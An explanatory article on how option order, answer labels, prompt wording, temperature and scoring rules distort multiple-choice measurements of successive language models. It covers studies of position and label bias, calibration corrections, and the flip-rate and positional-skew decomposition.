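# How answer order, labels and wording affect measurements of successive language models

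## What a test prompt contains and how its form can change the answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Researchers and companies test these models by sending them written questions, often multiple-choice ones because a computer can mark the answers easily. The text they send is called the prompt. The same question can be presented in many different prompts. The right answer can come first or last, be labeled A or D, and follow a long or short instruction. These choices give the model no information about which answer is right, but they can change its answer. An artifact is a difference in a measurement that comes from how testers presented or scored the question rather than from what they wanted to measure.

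Artifacts cause particular trouble when testers compare a new model with the one it replaces. Replacements now come every few months; Guo (2026) notes in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* that Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. Testers need to know whether models become less sensitive to how a question is asked as they improve, and how to tell a real change from an artifact when a new version answers differently from the old one.

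### One question and its parts

A test prompt might contain the question "Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?", the options A. Venus, B. Mars, C. Mercury and D. Earth, and the instruction "Reply with one letter only."

The content is the question and the four planets. The order is the sequence of the planets, and the labels are the letters beside them. The prompt also includes the wording of the instruction, which can make the same request in different ways, such as "Reply with one letter only" or "Which option is correct?" Many prompts also contain examples, which are other questions with their answers filled in, to show the model the expected pattern. A prompt without examples is "zero-shot", and one with a handful is "few-shot". The scoring rule, for instance "correct if the reply is C", turns the model's output into a mark and is separate from the prompt.

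A form is one way of presenting the content, with a particular order, labels, wording and format. Reordering and relabelling are easy to confuse. The table shows the planet question in four forms.

| Place in the list | Original | Reordered, letters stay in sequence | Relabelled, planets stay in place | Reordered, each planet keeps its letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A. Venus | A. Mercury | C. Venus | C. Mercury |
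| Second | B. Mars | B. Mars | B. Mars | B. Mars |
| Third | C. Mercury | C. Venus | A. Mercury | A. Venus |
| Fourth | D. Earth | D. Earth | D. Earth | D. Earth |

An ordinary reshuffle keeps the letters in sequence, so when Mercury moves from third place to first, its letter also changes from C to A. If the model then stops choosing Mercury, the tester cannot know whether the place or the letter caused the change. Two other forms change only one of these at a time: relabelling gives Mercury a new letter in the same place, and moving each planet together with its letter gives Mercury a new place with the same letter. With all four forms, a tester can separate position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, from label bias, a tendency to choose it because of the letter, number or word beside it. The answer key has to follow the content, so the correct letter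 is C in the original, A in the reshuffled and relabelled forms, and C when the planets and letters move together.

Reordering the answer options changes the content of some questions. "All of the above", for example, makes sense at the end of a list but little sense at the start. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, drew 1,140 questions from MMLU, a widely used test that spans 57 subjects, and found 78 with an option that refers to the others. Such an option was the correct answer in 41 questions, and in 37 of those it was at D. A model that did badly on these questions would seem to have trouble with answers in the fourth position when its real difficulty was with the content.

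### From prompt to probabilities

A model does not process a prompt letter by letter. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which Anthropic's *Glossary* describes as the smallest units of a language model: words, parts of words, characters or even bytes. For every token in its vocabulary the model then computes a score for how well that token would continue the prompt. A standard formula, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

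p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains that dividing by a small T widens the differences between scores, so the highest-scoring token gets most of the probability. A large T narrows the differences. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most probable token.

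Suppose, for example, that only the four letters have any real chance of following the planet question, and that C scores 2.0, A scores 1.5, and B and D score 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 53% for C, 32% for A, and 7% each for B and D. At 0.5, they are about 71% for C and 26% for A. At 2, they are about 40% for C and 31% for A.

If a tester sends this prompt a hundred times at a temperature of 1, the reply will be C about 53 times and A about 32 times. The tester can measure this random variation with exact repeats, in which the same prompt is sent again unchanged. More repeats give a steadier average.

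Suppose instead that the model has a systematic leaning towards the letter A, which adds 0.7 to A's score whichever planet stands beside it. At a temperature of 1, A now has a probability of 49% and C has 40%. At a temperature of 0, the reply changes from C to A, so a thousand exact repeats would give the same wrong answer and look perfectly reliable. Only a change of form, such as giving Mercury the letter A, would expose the leaning. Its effect also depends on how close the scores were. If C had scored 5.0 to begin with, the extra 0.7 for A would not have changed the reply at a temperature of 0.

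Testers long set the temperature to 0 to remove chance, but this never worked completely. Anthropic warns in its glossary that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at that setting. Many recent models no longer allow it. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus versions reject any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the same restriction for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For these models, sending exactly the same prompt several times is the practical way to find out how much of a difference is due to chance.

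### Two ways of reading the answer

A tester can read the model's choice from the probabilities or from the text that it writes.

In *PalmX 2025* (2025), a test of knowledge about Arabic and Islamic culture, the prompt contains the question and the lettered options. The software computes how probable each letter is as the next token and counts the most probable letter as the answer, so the model doesn't need to write anything. Scoring the letter rather than the full text of the option also keeps long options from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens.

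In a variant called "cloze" scoring, the software attaches each option to the question separately and computes the probability of the option's text. Because each prompt contains only one option, the order of the options cannot matter, but the model also cannot compare them. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) compares cloze scoring with lettered scoring.

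The second way is to let the model reply and look for its choice in the text. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, and the result can differ from the most probable letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two causes. A reply may begin with words such as "I believe", so the first token is not an option letter. Or it may begin "A possible answer could be C", and a program that reads only the first token records A.

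Some chat models scored much higher on their written answers than on their first-token probabilities. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% on MMLU by first-token probabilities and 50.8% by written answers. Llama2-7b-Chat rose from 34.9% to 43.1%, while Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 hardly changed, from 53.2% to 53.6%. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities are also more sensitive to prompt format and more prone to favour particular options. Some of the order sensitivity in older studies may therefore come from scoring by first-token probabilities and not from the answers a user would have seen.

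Testers of the leading commercial models can mostly no longer choose between scoring option probabilities and scoring written answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o still provided the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens, and *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, found that the option letters were consistently among them. GPT-6 Astra provides no token probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level mathematics questions, makes the usual compromise of using option probabilities for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and written answers for closed ones. A table that compares the two kinds of model therefore also compares two scoring rules.

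### The finding of 2023

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, drew wide attention to the problem by reporting a performance gap of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the options. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), on five sets of questions with three to five options each. On one question from a test of common sense, GPT-4 first answered "hen house", then switched to "outside of bedroom window" after they rearranged the options at A, C and E.

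The gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when every question uses the answer order that helps it most and its accuracy when every question uses the order that hurts it most. The researchers chose these orders separately for each question, knowing the correct answer, so the gap does not show how much a single reshuffle would change a score. The following ranges come from their zero-shot results.

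| Question set | Options | GPT-4: usual accuracy (worst to best) | InstructGPT: usual accuracy (worst to best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 5 | 84.3% (71.7 to 94.6) | 72.3% (48.3 to 91.4) |
| Logical deduction | 3 | 92.3% (84.2 to 97.3) | 64.0% (24.6 to 98.7) |
| Abstract algebra | 4 | 57.0% (27.0 to 80.0) | 33.0% (2.0 to 72.0) |
| High school chemistry | 4 | 71.9% (48.3 to 90.1) | 44.8% (16.3 to 82.8) |
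| Professional law | 4 | 66.1% (53.4 to 78.2) | 48.6% (23.7 to 74.3) |

This measure is so severe that a program that always replies "A" would show a gap of 100 points, scoring 100% under the most helpful orders and 0% under the most harmful, while its accuracy on randomly ordered four-option questions would stay near 25%. Random variation can also widen the gap, since one unlucky reply is enough to count against a question, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka do not report running identical prompts more than once. When they took the majority answer over ten random orders, accuracy rose by at most 2 points for GPT-4 and 8 for InstructGPT. The large gaps are therefore evidence that many individual answers were unstable, but they do not show that published scores were wrong by 50 points.

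Adding examples to the prompt did not cure the instability. With one example, InstructGPT's accuracy on logical deduction still ranged from 16% to 97%.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed that the instability arises when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options and a position bias decides which one it picks. The invented numbers above show such a close contest. In support, they found that the gap was larger where the models made more errors, and that more than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 was unstable were also unstable for InstructGPT. Many of these had near-synonyms among the options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive" in a question about goods on sale. When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models replied "yes" for over 94% of the unstable questions. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the rate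 for stable questions.

Both models are now outdated. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, as it had announced in *GPT-4 API general availability*, and has since moved on to GPT-6.2. The instability has persisted, at least in smaller models. Hanna and Feng rotated the answer options in their MMLU questions, with the temperature set to 0. GPT-4.1 mini switched to an option with different content at least once on 20% of the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 23%.

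### Why comparing versions is harder

A version is one named release of a model, but a company can later use the same name for a different model. For example, OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November. Once OpenAI has moved a model to the "shutdown" stage, the model no longer accepts requests through the standard interface, and nobody outside the company can test the old version with a new form of the prompt.

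Recent models also have a reasoning setting, which testers use to ask for more or less step-by-step working before the answer. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. A tester who changes only the model's name in a request may also change the reasoning setting. According to Anthropic's migration guide, a request that omits the thinking option runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 but with thinking on Claude Opus 5. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, Anthropic also changed how many tokens correspond to each effort level.

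When two versions give different answers, the newer one may differ in ability, in the values or standards it applies, or only in how it reacts to the form of the prompt. A single score cannot show which of these differs. If a test puts the correct answer at D too often, a version that favours D more will gain points without knowing more. If a survey question on assisted dying lists "acceptable" first, a version that more often picks an option because it is first will seem to hold a more permissive opinion.

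In Guo's study of automated peer review, changes to the prompt did not remove a large difference between two model versions. On 183 randomly drawn submissions to a machine-learning conference, the share rated on the "accept" side was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. Chance cannot account for the drop, because when Guo ran identical prompts again on a smaller sample of 24 papers, only one paper per version switched sides. Guo also removed a sentence about scoring standards, stated an acceptance rate of 30%, and replaced the general instructions that come with Anthropic's software. The gap stayed between 43 and 79 points throughout. Other wordings might narrow it, but these results leave little doubt that Opus 5.5 is the harsher reviewer on this task.

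Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of open-weight models score research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, whereas version 3.1 had spread its scores out. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the standard deviation of version 3.2's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, while the spread of version 3.1's scores stayed the same. Part of the apparent loss of ability to tell proposals apart was therefore due to the original wording, which affected only version 3.2. Even with the better wording, the spread of version 3.2's scores was at least 42% below that of version 3.1's.

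## Preferences for a label or a position when no option is better

A preference for one letter changes an answer only when the options' scores are close, as in the planet example. Researchers can bring the scores as close as possible by asking questions whose options are all equally acceptable, or nearly so. Any regular pattern in the answers must then come from the labels, the positions or the wording.

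### Choosing among meaningless labels

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked 59 model versions to pick one label from a list of four, such as ZK, MP, RV and QT. They told each version that the labels were arbitrary and meaningless. They sent each version 50 requests, varying the order of the labels, and asked for a temperature of 0. The table counts the usable replies of two versions by the label chosen and, separately, by its position in the list.

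| | Cohere Command (48 replies) | Grok 3 (50 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| ZK | 0 | 9 |
| MP | 1 | 16 |
| RV | 47 | 11 |
| QT | 0 | 14 |
| First place | 10 | 50 |
| Second place | 15 | 0 |
| Third place | 13 | 0 |
| Fourth place | 10 | 0 |

Cohere Command picked RV almost every time, regardless of its position. Grok 3 always picked the first option, so its label counts only show how often each label came first. A test that used only one order could not have distinguished these two patterns.

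Satla and Nagaraj measure unevenness with total variation, which for four labels is

TV = ½ × Σ |p(i) − ¼|

where p(i) is the share of replies that went to label i. For Cohere Command's labels the shares are 0, 1/48, 47/48 and 0. Their distances from a quarter are 0.250, 0.229, 0.729 and 0.250, which add up to 1.458, and half of that is 0.729. In other words, about 73% of the replies (35 of the 48) would have to move from RV to other labels to produce an even split. The highest possible value with four options is 0.75, which Grok 3 reaches when the replies are counted by position.

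The same calculation gives 0.08 for Cohere Command's positions and 0.10 for Grok 3's labels. A program that picked at random would average about 0.10 over 50 replies, because small samples are rarely perfectly even, so these values are not evidence of a preference.

Across the 59 versions, the models' choices favored some labels more than chance would explain in 743 of 1,053 conditions. Each condition was a combination of version, task and label set, and the researchers tested all those with at least 40 usable replies. The tasks asked for a choice, a full ranking, or a choice with an explanation. This happened in 55% of conditions with arbitrary identifiers such as RV, 79% with labels that look ordered, such as A1, and 78% with familiar words. Llama 3.1 405B chose A1 in all 50 replies to one task, Command R Plus chose "risky" in 47 of 49, and GPT-5.5 chose "stable" in 44 of 50.

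Some models may treat such labels as information despite the instruction. Satla and Nagaraj found four explanations in which Command R treated A1's low number as a sign of higher priority. Models show a similar regularity when asked for a random whole number between 1 and 10. The most frequent reply was 7 for 38 of 43 versions, and on average a version gave its most common number in 94% of its replies.

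The position results do not support a general rule that models favor the first option. The first option's share of answers differed from a quarter in 477 of 711 conditions, but it was above a quarter in 266 of them and below in 211. Averaging over all versions would hide much of this, because versions that choose the first option more often offset those that choose it less often.

At a temperature of 0, a total variation of 0.7 shows that one label leads consistently but not by how much, so a modest difference in content might be enough to overcome the lead. The coverage is also uneven, with 44 of the 59 versions coming from OpenAI and several reasoning models giving almost no valid replies (11 out of 2,250 for GPT-5 and 2 for o1). OpenAI's large share matters less than it might seem, because the average total variation was 0.33 when every version counted equally and 0.32 when every family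 of related releases did.

### Why some answers start ahead

A model assigns some probability to each possible answer even when the question gives no reason to choose it, and this probability is called the answer's prior. To estimate it, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, one review with the answer "Negative" and one with the answer "Positive". They then put "N/A" where the next review should have been. An unbiased model would have given each answer a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

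Zhao and colleagues traced such priors to three sources. The first is how common a word is in ordinary text. In a test with equal numbers of articles on 14 topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and how often it chose a topic correlated at 0.67 with how often the topic's name appeared on the web. The other two sources are in the examples that precede the question. GPT-3 tended to repeat the most frequent answer among them, and also the last one. After three positive reviews and one negative one, in that order, a small version of GPT-3 answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time. Rearranging the same four examples could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

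Researchers can also use the estimate from "N/A" to correct the model's answers, by dividing each answer's probability by its prior. Suppose GPT-3 gives a new review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing by the priors, 61.8% and 38.2%, yields 0.97 and 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative". Zhao and colleagues raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points this way.

The method assumes that "N/A" has no content, which is not always true. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both, the two texts match, and the model leans towards saying that one follows from the other. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found that the correction can also fail on lettered questions. Applying it to Llama 3.1 8B on the social-science part of MMLU lowered accuracy by 14 points and made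 the answers much less evenly spread over the four letters. The same correction raised accuracy by about 12 points on a set of yes-or-no questions, so whether a prior estimated from an empty prompt helps or harms accuracy can depend on the question format.

### The pull of the letter A

Models also have baseline preferences for certain answer letters. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The questions cover facts such as a person's sex or health insurance, but the prompt doesn't describe a person, so the content gives the models little reason to prefer one option.

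The researchers read the probability of each letter and averaged it over different orders of the answers, with the letters always in alphabetical sequence. They defined A-bias as

A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

where k is the number of options. On a two-option question, a model that always answers "A" has an A-bias of 0.5. All 43 models showed a substantial A-bias on these questions. In models with no more than a few billion parameters it was so strong that they came close to answering "A" regardless of the question. Simply reversing the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

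Averaging over the answer orders removed most of the models' apparent opinions. The researchers measured how evenly each model spread its probability with normalized entropy, which is 0 when one answer receives all the probability and 1 when all answers receive the same amount. Before averaging, entropy rose with model size, as if larger models represented more varied populations. After averaging, it was close to 1 on every question for every base model (a model trained only to continue text). The fixed answer order had caused the apparent difference between small and large base models.

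After the averaging, the answers of models further trained to follow instructions still varied somewhat between questions, but this variation did not make them resemble the public's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the census figures, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Most models seemed to best match whichever population group's answers were most evenly divided.

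Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that "A" benefits from being a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, the small models leaned towards "I" instead of "A". This fits the word-frequency explanation well, since "I" has no special place in the alphabet and is not a usual label for a first option.

They then labeled the options with letters that have more similar frequencies in English, such as R, S, N and L. The share of questions with a significant label bias fell somewhat, but position bias became substantially stronger in models of all sizes. Removing familiar labels may therefore expose a position bias that the labels had been masking.

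### Separating the letter from its place

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated label bias from position bias on questions with correct answers. They first showed that 20 models of that period had letter preferences on such questions too. On 1,000 MMLU questions whose correct answers were split evenly among the four letters, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored C, choosing it 32.3% of the time.

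For each letter, the researchers computed the share of questions that a model answered correctly when the right answer had that letter. They measured the imbalance as the standard deviation of the four shares, which was 5.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU. They then printed the letters in random sequences such as B, D, A, C, so that each letter appeared in every position. If the model had been favoring positions, the imbalance between letters should have largely disappeared, but it hardly changed, at 5.1 points. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the imbalance dropped to 1.0 points.

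This is strong evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo's leaning was mainly towards particular letters. The second step is less clean than the first, because removing the letters also changed how the researchers scored the answers, and for the open-weight models they had to switch to cloze scoring. Without the letters, position bias was still pronounced in Llama 30B and Falcon 40B and small in Llama 13B. In Llama 2 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the imbalance on MMLU, which suggests that a letter preference and a position preference had been partly canceling each other out.

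Word frequency cannot explain all of these preferences. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent letter preference among models of different sizes from the same family, although the models had learned from the same text. If letter frequency in that text alone determined the preference, all of them should prefer the same letters. The experiment with "I" supports frequency as a major cause in small base models, but in larger models other effects of training evidently alter or override it.

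A direct instruction also failed to remove the letter preferences. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, the imbalance on MMLU rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the imbalance only to 4.5. To correct for the preferences, they instead estimated the model's prior for each letter from a small sample of reordered questions.

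### How position enters the calculation

Priors can explain a preference for RV in any position, but not why Grok 3 always picks whichever option comes first. To favor a position, a model must process the same words differently depending on where they appear. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the numbers that represent a token by mixing in a weighted average of the numbers for other tokens.

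Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that only two components of this design depend on order. One is the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the representation of option D can include information about option A, but not the other way round. The other is the position encoding, which changes the attention between two tokens according to how far apart they are.

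The causal mask gives early text an advantage that grows from layer to layer. In an example with three tokens, each token divides its attention equally between itself and any tokens before it. After one layer, each of the three supplies a third of the last token's information. In the second layer, the middle token already contains information from the first and passes it on. The first token's share of the last token's information rises to 61% after the second layer and 79% after the third.

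Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general form of this result. In a simplified network that consists only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. The share of a later token, in place j, is at most

C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

after t layers, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The limit shrinks with every layer, and faster for tokens further along. The theorem should not be read as a prediction that models will choose the first option. The first token of a prompt usually belongs to the instruction, and the calculation concerns how much information flows from each place, not which answer the model gives.

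Position encodings have the opposite effect. The most widely used method, rotary position embedding, tends to reduce attention between distant tokens, which favors text near the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues observed both effects when they gave Llama 3 8B twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. Attention between documents generally helped most when the right document came early, while the position encoding favored documents near the end. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) adds a third influence, the attention sink, in which models give the first tokens a large share of attention regardless of what those tokens mean.

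Even models of the same family can favour different positions. Wang and colleagues had Qwen 1.5 models pick the better of two replies. The version with 1.8 billion parameters was right 36% of the time when the better reply came first and 66% when it came second, so it leaned towards the second. The version with 110 billion parameters was right 87% and 76% of the time, so it leaned towards the first. The models' basic design explains why order can matter, but their size and training appear to determine which position they favour.

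Wang and colleagues confirmed the first half of this by changing the two components. They let the replies draw on each other in both directions, and assigned positions by how relevant the replies were to each other instead of by their order in the prompt. They proved that the order of the replies then no longer affects the output. The change requires access to a model's internals, so testers of closed commercial models cannot use it.

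### Crossing order, labels and wording

The experiments described so far mostly change one or two features of a prompt. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) varied five. They showed a model three sets of items, such as three lists of countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They varied the order of those two sets, the order of their labels, the type of label (letters or symbols), the wording ("closer" or "farther"), and whether the model had to justify its answer. Each feature had two options, and they tested all 32 combinations on each of 180 groups of sets.

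The sets were drawn at random, and each appeared equally often in each position and under each label, so an unbiased model should choose the first option half the time and the label B half the time. The table shows the results for three models.

| Model | First of the two options | B rather than C | Percent sign rather than asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.2% | 64.1% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 | 63.2% | 74.3% | 54.2% |
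| Llama 3.1 | 58.1% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

GPT-4, GPT-3's far more capable successor, leaned more strongly towards the first option and towards B. Only its preference between the two symbols was weaker. A tester who corrected GPT-4's answers using the leanings measured in GPT-3 would have corrected too little in two columns and too much in the third.

The features also changed each other's effects. GPT-4 chose the first option 53.6% of the time when the labels were letters and 73.4% when they were symbols. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw the same pattern in older models, where position had more influence when labels had less. The pattern is not universal, since unusual labels reduced neither bias in Llama 3.1. Asking GPT-4 for a justification lowered its choice of the first option from 67.9% to 58.3% and its choice of B from 78.8% to 69.5%. The same request strengthened GPT-3's preference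 for the first option.

GPT-4 chose B 79.7% of the time when asked which set was closer to A, and 68.6% when asked which was farther. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the letters may have become part of the comparison, because B is closer to A in the alphabet than C is. That would favor C when the question asked for the farther set, but GPT-4 still favored B, so it must also have preferred the letter itself. It chose B most often, in 91.7% of cases, with the most ordinary prompt, which had the labels in the order A, B, C and the word "closer".

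In a second experiment, which used single words instead of sets, Brucks and Toubia told the models that they had randomized the order and labels. GPT-4 still chose the first option 63.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 switched to favoring the second option, and did the same when told that the order was deliberate. Zheng and colleagues found a similar result, which suggests that a warning in the prompt is a poor remedy and can introduce a new artifact.

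Brucks and Toubia got better results by taking the majority answer over the 32 prompts for each group of sets. In the worst cases, individual prompts had led to the same arbitrary set every time, but the majority answer was that set 50.01% of the time for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1. This is a form of counterbalancing, or showing every option equally often in each position or under each label so that the effects of position or label cancel.

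The balanced design nearly guarantees an even split. A program that always picked the first option would favor each set in 16 of the 32 prompts, so its answers would split evenly despite being worthless. An even split therefore shows that the artifacts have canceled, but not that the remaining answers are good. Brucks and Toubia tested accuracy separately on single words, using a rough measure of similarity in meaning as the answer key, and found that the majority answers were also more accurate.

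### Do larger and newer models lean less?

Bhatt and Ivanova offer the most direct recent evidence that they do. They tested 12 open-weight models, made up of a smaller and a larger model from each of the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The questions' correct answers were divided equally among the possible labels, and the researchers used total variation to measure how far a model's answers departed from that even division.

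Larger models usually spread their answers more evenly than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned versions more evenly than base versions. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, total variation fell from 0.41 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.13 for the instruction-tuned version. On the science and engineering part of MMLU, it fell from 0.15 to 0.07. It fell only from 0.33 to 0.31 on a task in which the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

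These findings don't necessarily conflict with the 743 uneven conditions that Satla and Nagaraj found in a set that includes much newer models, because the two experiments measure different things. Bhatt and Ivanova's correct answers were evenly distributed, so a model that knew all of them would score a total variation of 0 whatever its preferences. The instruction-tuned Llama model in the yes-or-no test was also far more accurate than the base version (87% against 59%). Its answers must be more evenly spread partly because more of them were correct, which left fewer close cases for a prior to decide. When a model chooses between arbitrary labels, knowledge doesn't help, and even a very weak prior can determine every reply.

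Better models can therefore make fewer errors caused by labels and still prefer one label when no option is better. Satla and Nagaraj found no clear link between the two behaviors across 17 versions. Versions with stronger preferences among arbitrary labels did not reliably change more answers when the researchers relabeled questions that had correct answers. The estimate is imprecise with so few versions, so a moderate link remains possible.

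One comparison suggests that GPT-5.5 has weaker preferences than GPT-5.4. The average total variation fell from 0.30 for GPT-5.4 to 0.20 for GPT-5.5 on five sets of conditions with ordered labels, and from 0.43 to 0.30 on twelve sets with familiar words. A change in temperature could produce the same pattern. The researchers requested a temperature of 0 for both models but have no record of the setting actually used. In later tests, they ran GPT-5.4 at a requested temperature of 0 and GPT-5.5 without a temperature setting. If GPT-5.5 was already sampling at a higher temperature in the label experiment, its choices would have been more varied even if its prior was unchanged.

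A tester also can't assume that a leaning measured in one setting will carry over to another. Bhatt and Ivanova's correction subtracts a model's average score for each answer, estimated from a small set of balanced questions. They tested corrections from one setting in another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original gain in both accuracy and evenness. Only 10% of transfers succeeded between models of the same family, 10% between prompt formats, and 22% between question sets of the same type.

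## Measuring order sensitivity and correcting for it

A model's preference for an option letter or position matters on a test only when it changes the model's answers. To measure the effect, a tester needs to know how many answers change when the options are reordered, and whether the changed answers cluster on particular letters. Most bias scores combine these two measures. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves that one common score is exactly their product, and uses this result to examine what the usual corrections change.

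### Rotating the options

Ok and colleagues use cyclic reordering. The tester asks a four-option question four times, each time moving every option down one place and the last option to the top. The letters stay in alphabetical order. The table shows this for the planet question, with replies from two imaginary models.

| Order | A | B | C | D | Reply of a model that always picks Mercury | Planet picked by a model that always replies "A" |
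|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Venus | Mars | Mercury | Earth | C | Venus |
| Moved once | Earth | Venus | Mars | Mercury | D | Earth |
| Moved twice | Mercury | Earth | Venus | Mars | A | Mercury |
| Moved three times | Mars | Mercury | Earth | Venus | B | Mars |

Each planet appears once under each letter, so the design is counterbalanced. Because letters and positions move together, the tester measures label bias and position bias combined.

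A question flips if the content the model chooses differs between at least two of the orders. The flip rate, FL, is the share of questions that flip, and calculating it doesn't require an answer key. The tester compares the planets chosen, not the letters, so this question flips even for the model that always replies "A".

Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, behaved like this on a school science question about the type of energy a radiator gives off. It replied "A" in all four orders and so chose heat, electrical, solar and light in turn. The preference for A was not overwhelming, since "heat" still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability when it was listed under another letter, against 56%, 56% and 68% for the answer listed under A.

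Four options have 24 possible orders, and an answer that is stable across four of them may flip in another. Ok and colleagues tested some of their models on all 24 orders and found an average flip rate of 47%, compared with 38% for the four rotations. Testing only the rotations therefore undercounts flips, but the results ranked almost the same either way.

### Why the spread of letters is a product

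Let K be the number of options and f(r) the share of all answers, over all questions and orders, that fall on letter r. A model that ignores order puts 1/K of its answers on each letter. The usual score for unevenness is the standard deviation of these shares, which Ok and colleagues call the pooled SD:

std(f) = √[ (1/K) × Σ (f(r) − 1/K)² ]

The derivation takes four steps.

1. If a question never flips, the model picks the same content in all K orders. That content stands once at each letter, so the answers to this question are perfectly even, whether they are right or wrong.
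2. Let g(r) be the share of answers on letter r among the questions that do flip. These questions make up a share FL of the total, so f(r) = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × g(r).
3. Subtracting 1/K from both sides leaves f(r) − 1/K = FL × (g(r) − 1/K).
4. Every letter's deviation is thus FL times its deviation among the flipping questions, and the same holds for the standard deviation: std(f) = FL × std(g).

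The positional skew is std(g). With four options, it ranges from 0, when the answers to flipping questions are spread evenly across the letters, to 0.43, when they all fall on one letter.

The result follows from arithmetic, regardless of why models change their answers, provided each option appears equally often at each letter. When Ok and colleagues used random sets of four orders, the pooled SD typically differed from the product by about a sixth.

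Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) had already noted, in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, that a model can be sensitive to order without favoring any position overall, but cannot favor a position if its probabilities never depend on order. The newer result gives the exact relation between sensitivity to order and preference for a position.

### Two models with the same spread

Suppose that two models each have a pooled SD of 0.02 on four-option questions. The numbers below are invented.

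| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Positional skew | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Answers to flipping questions on A, B, C, D | 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 45%, 45%, 5%, 5% |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 27%, 27%, 23%, 23% | 27%, 27%, 23%, 23% |
| Pooled SD | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The two models have identical letter counts but would serve a user very differently. If someone asks model X 100 questions, each in a single order, about 40 of its answers would have been different in some other order. Knowing that X leans slightly towards A and B does little to identify or correct them. Only about 10 of model Y's answers depend on order, but they are easy to steer. On these questions, Y picks the option at A 45% of the time and the option at D only 5% of the time, so a seller could profit by listing a product first.

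Over all questions, moving an option from D to A raises its chance of selection by an average of 4 percentage points in both models. The increase is 10 points on 40% of questions for X and 40 points on 10% of questions for Y. A tester who looks only at the overall averages would miss this difference.

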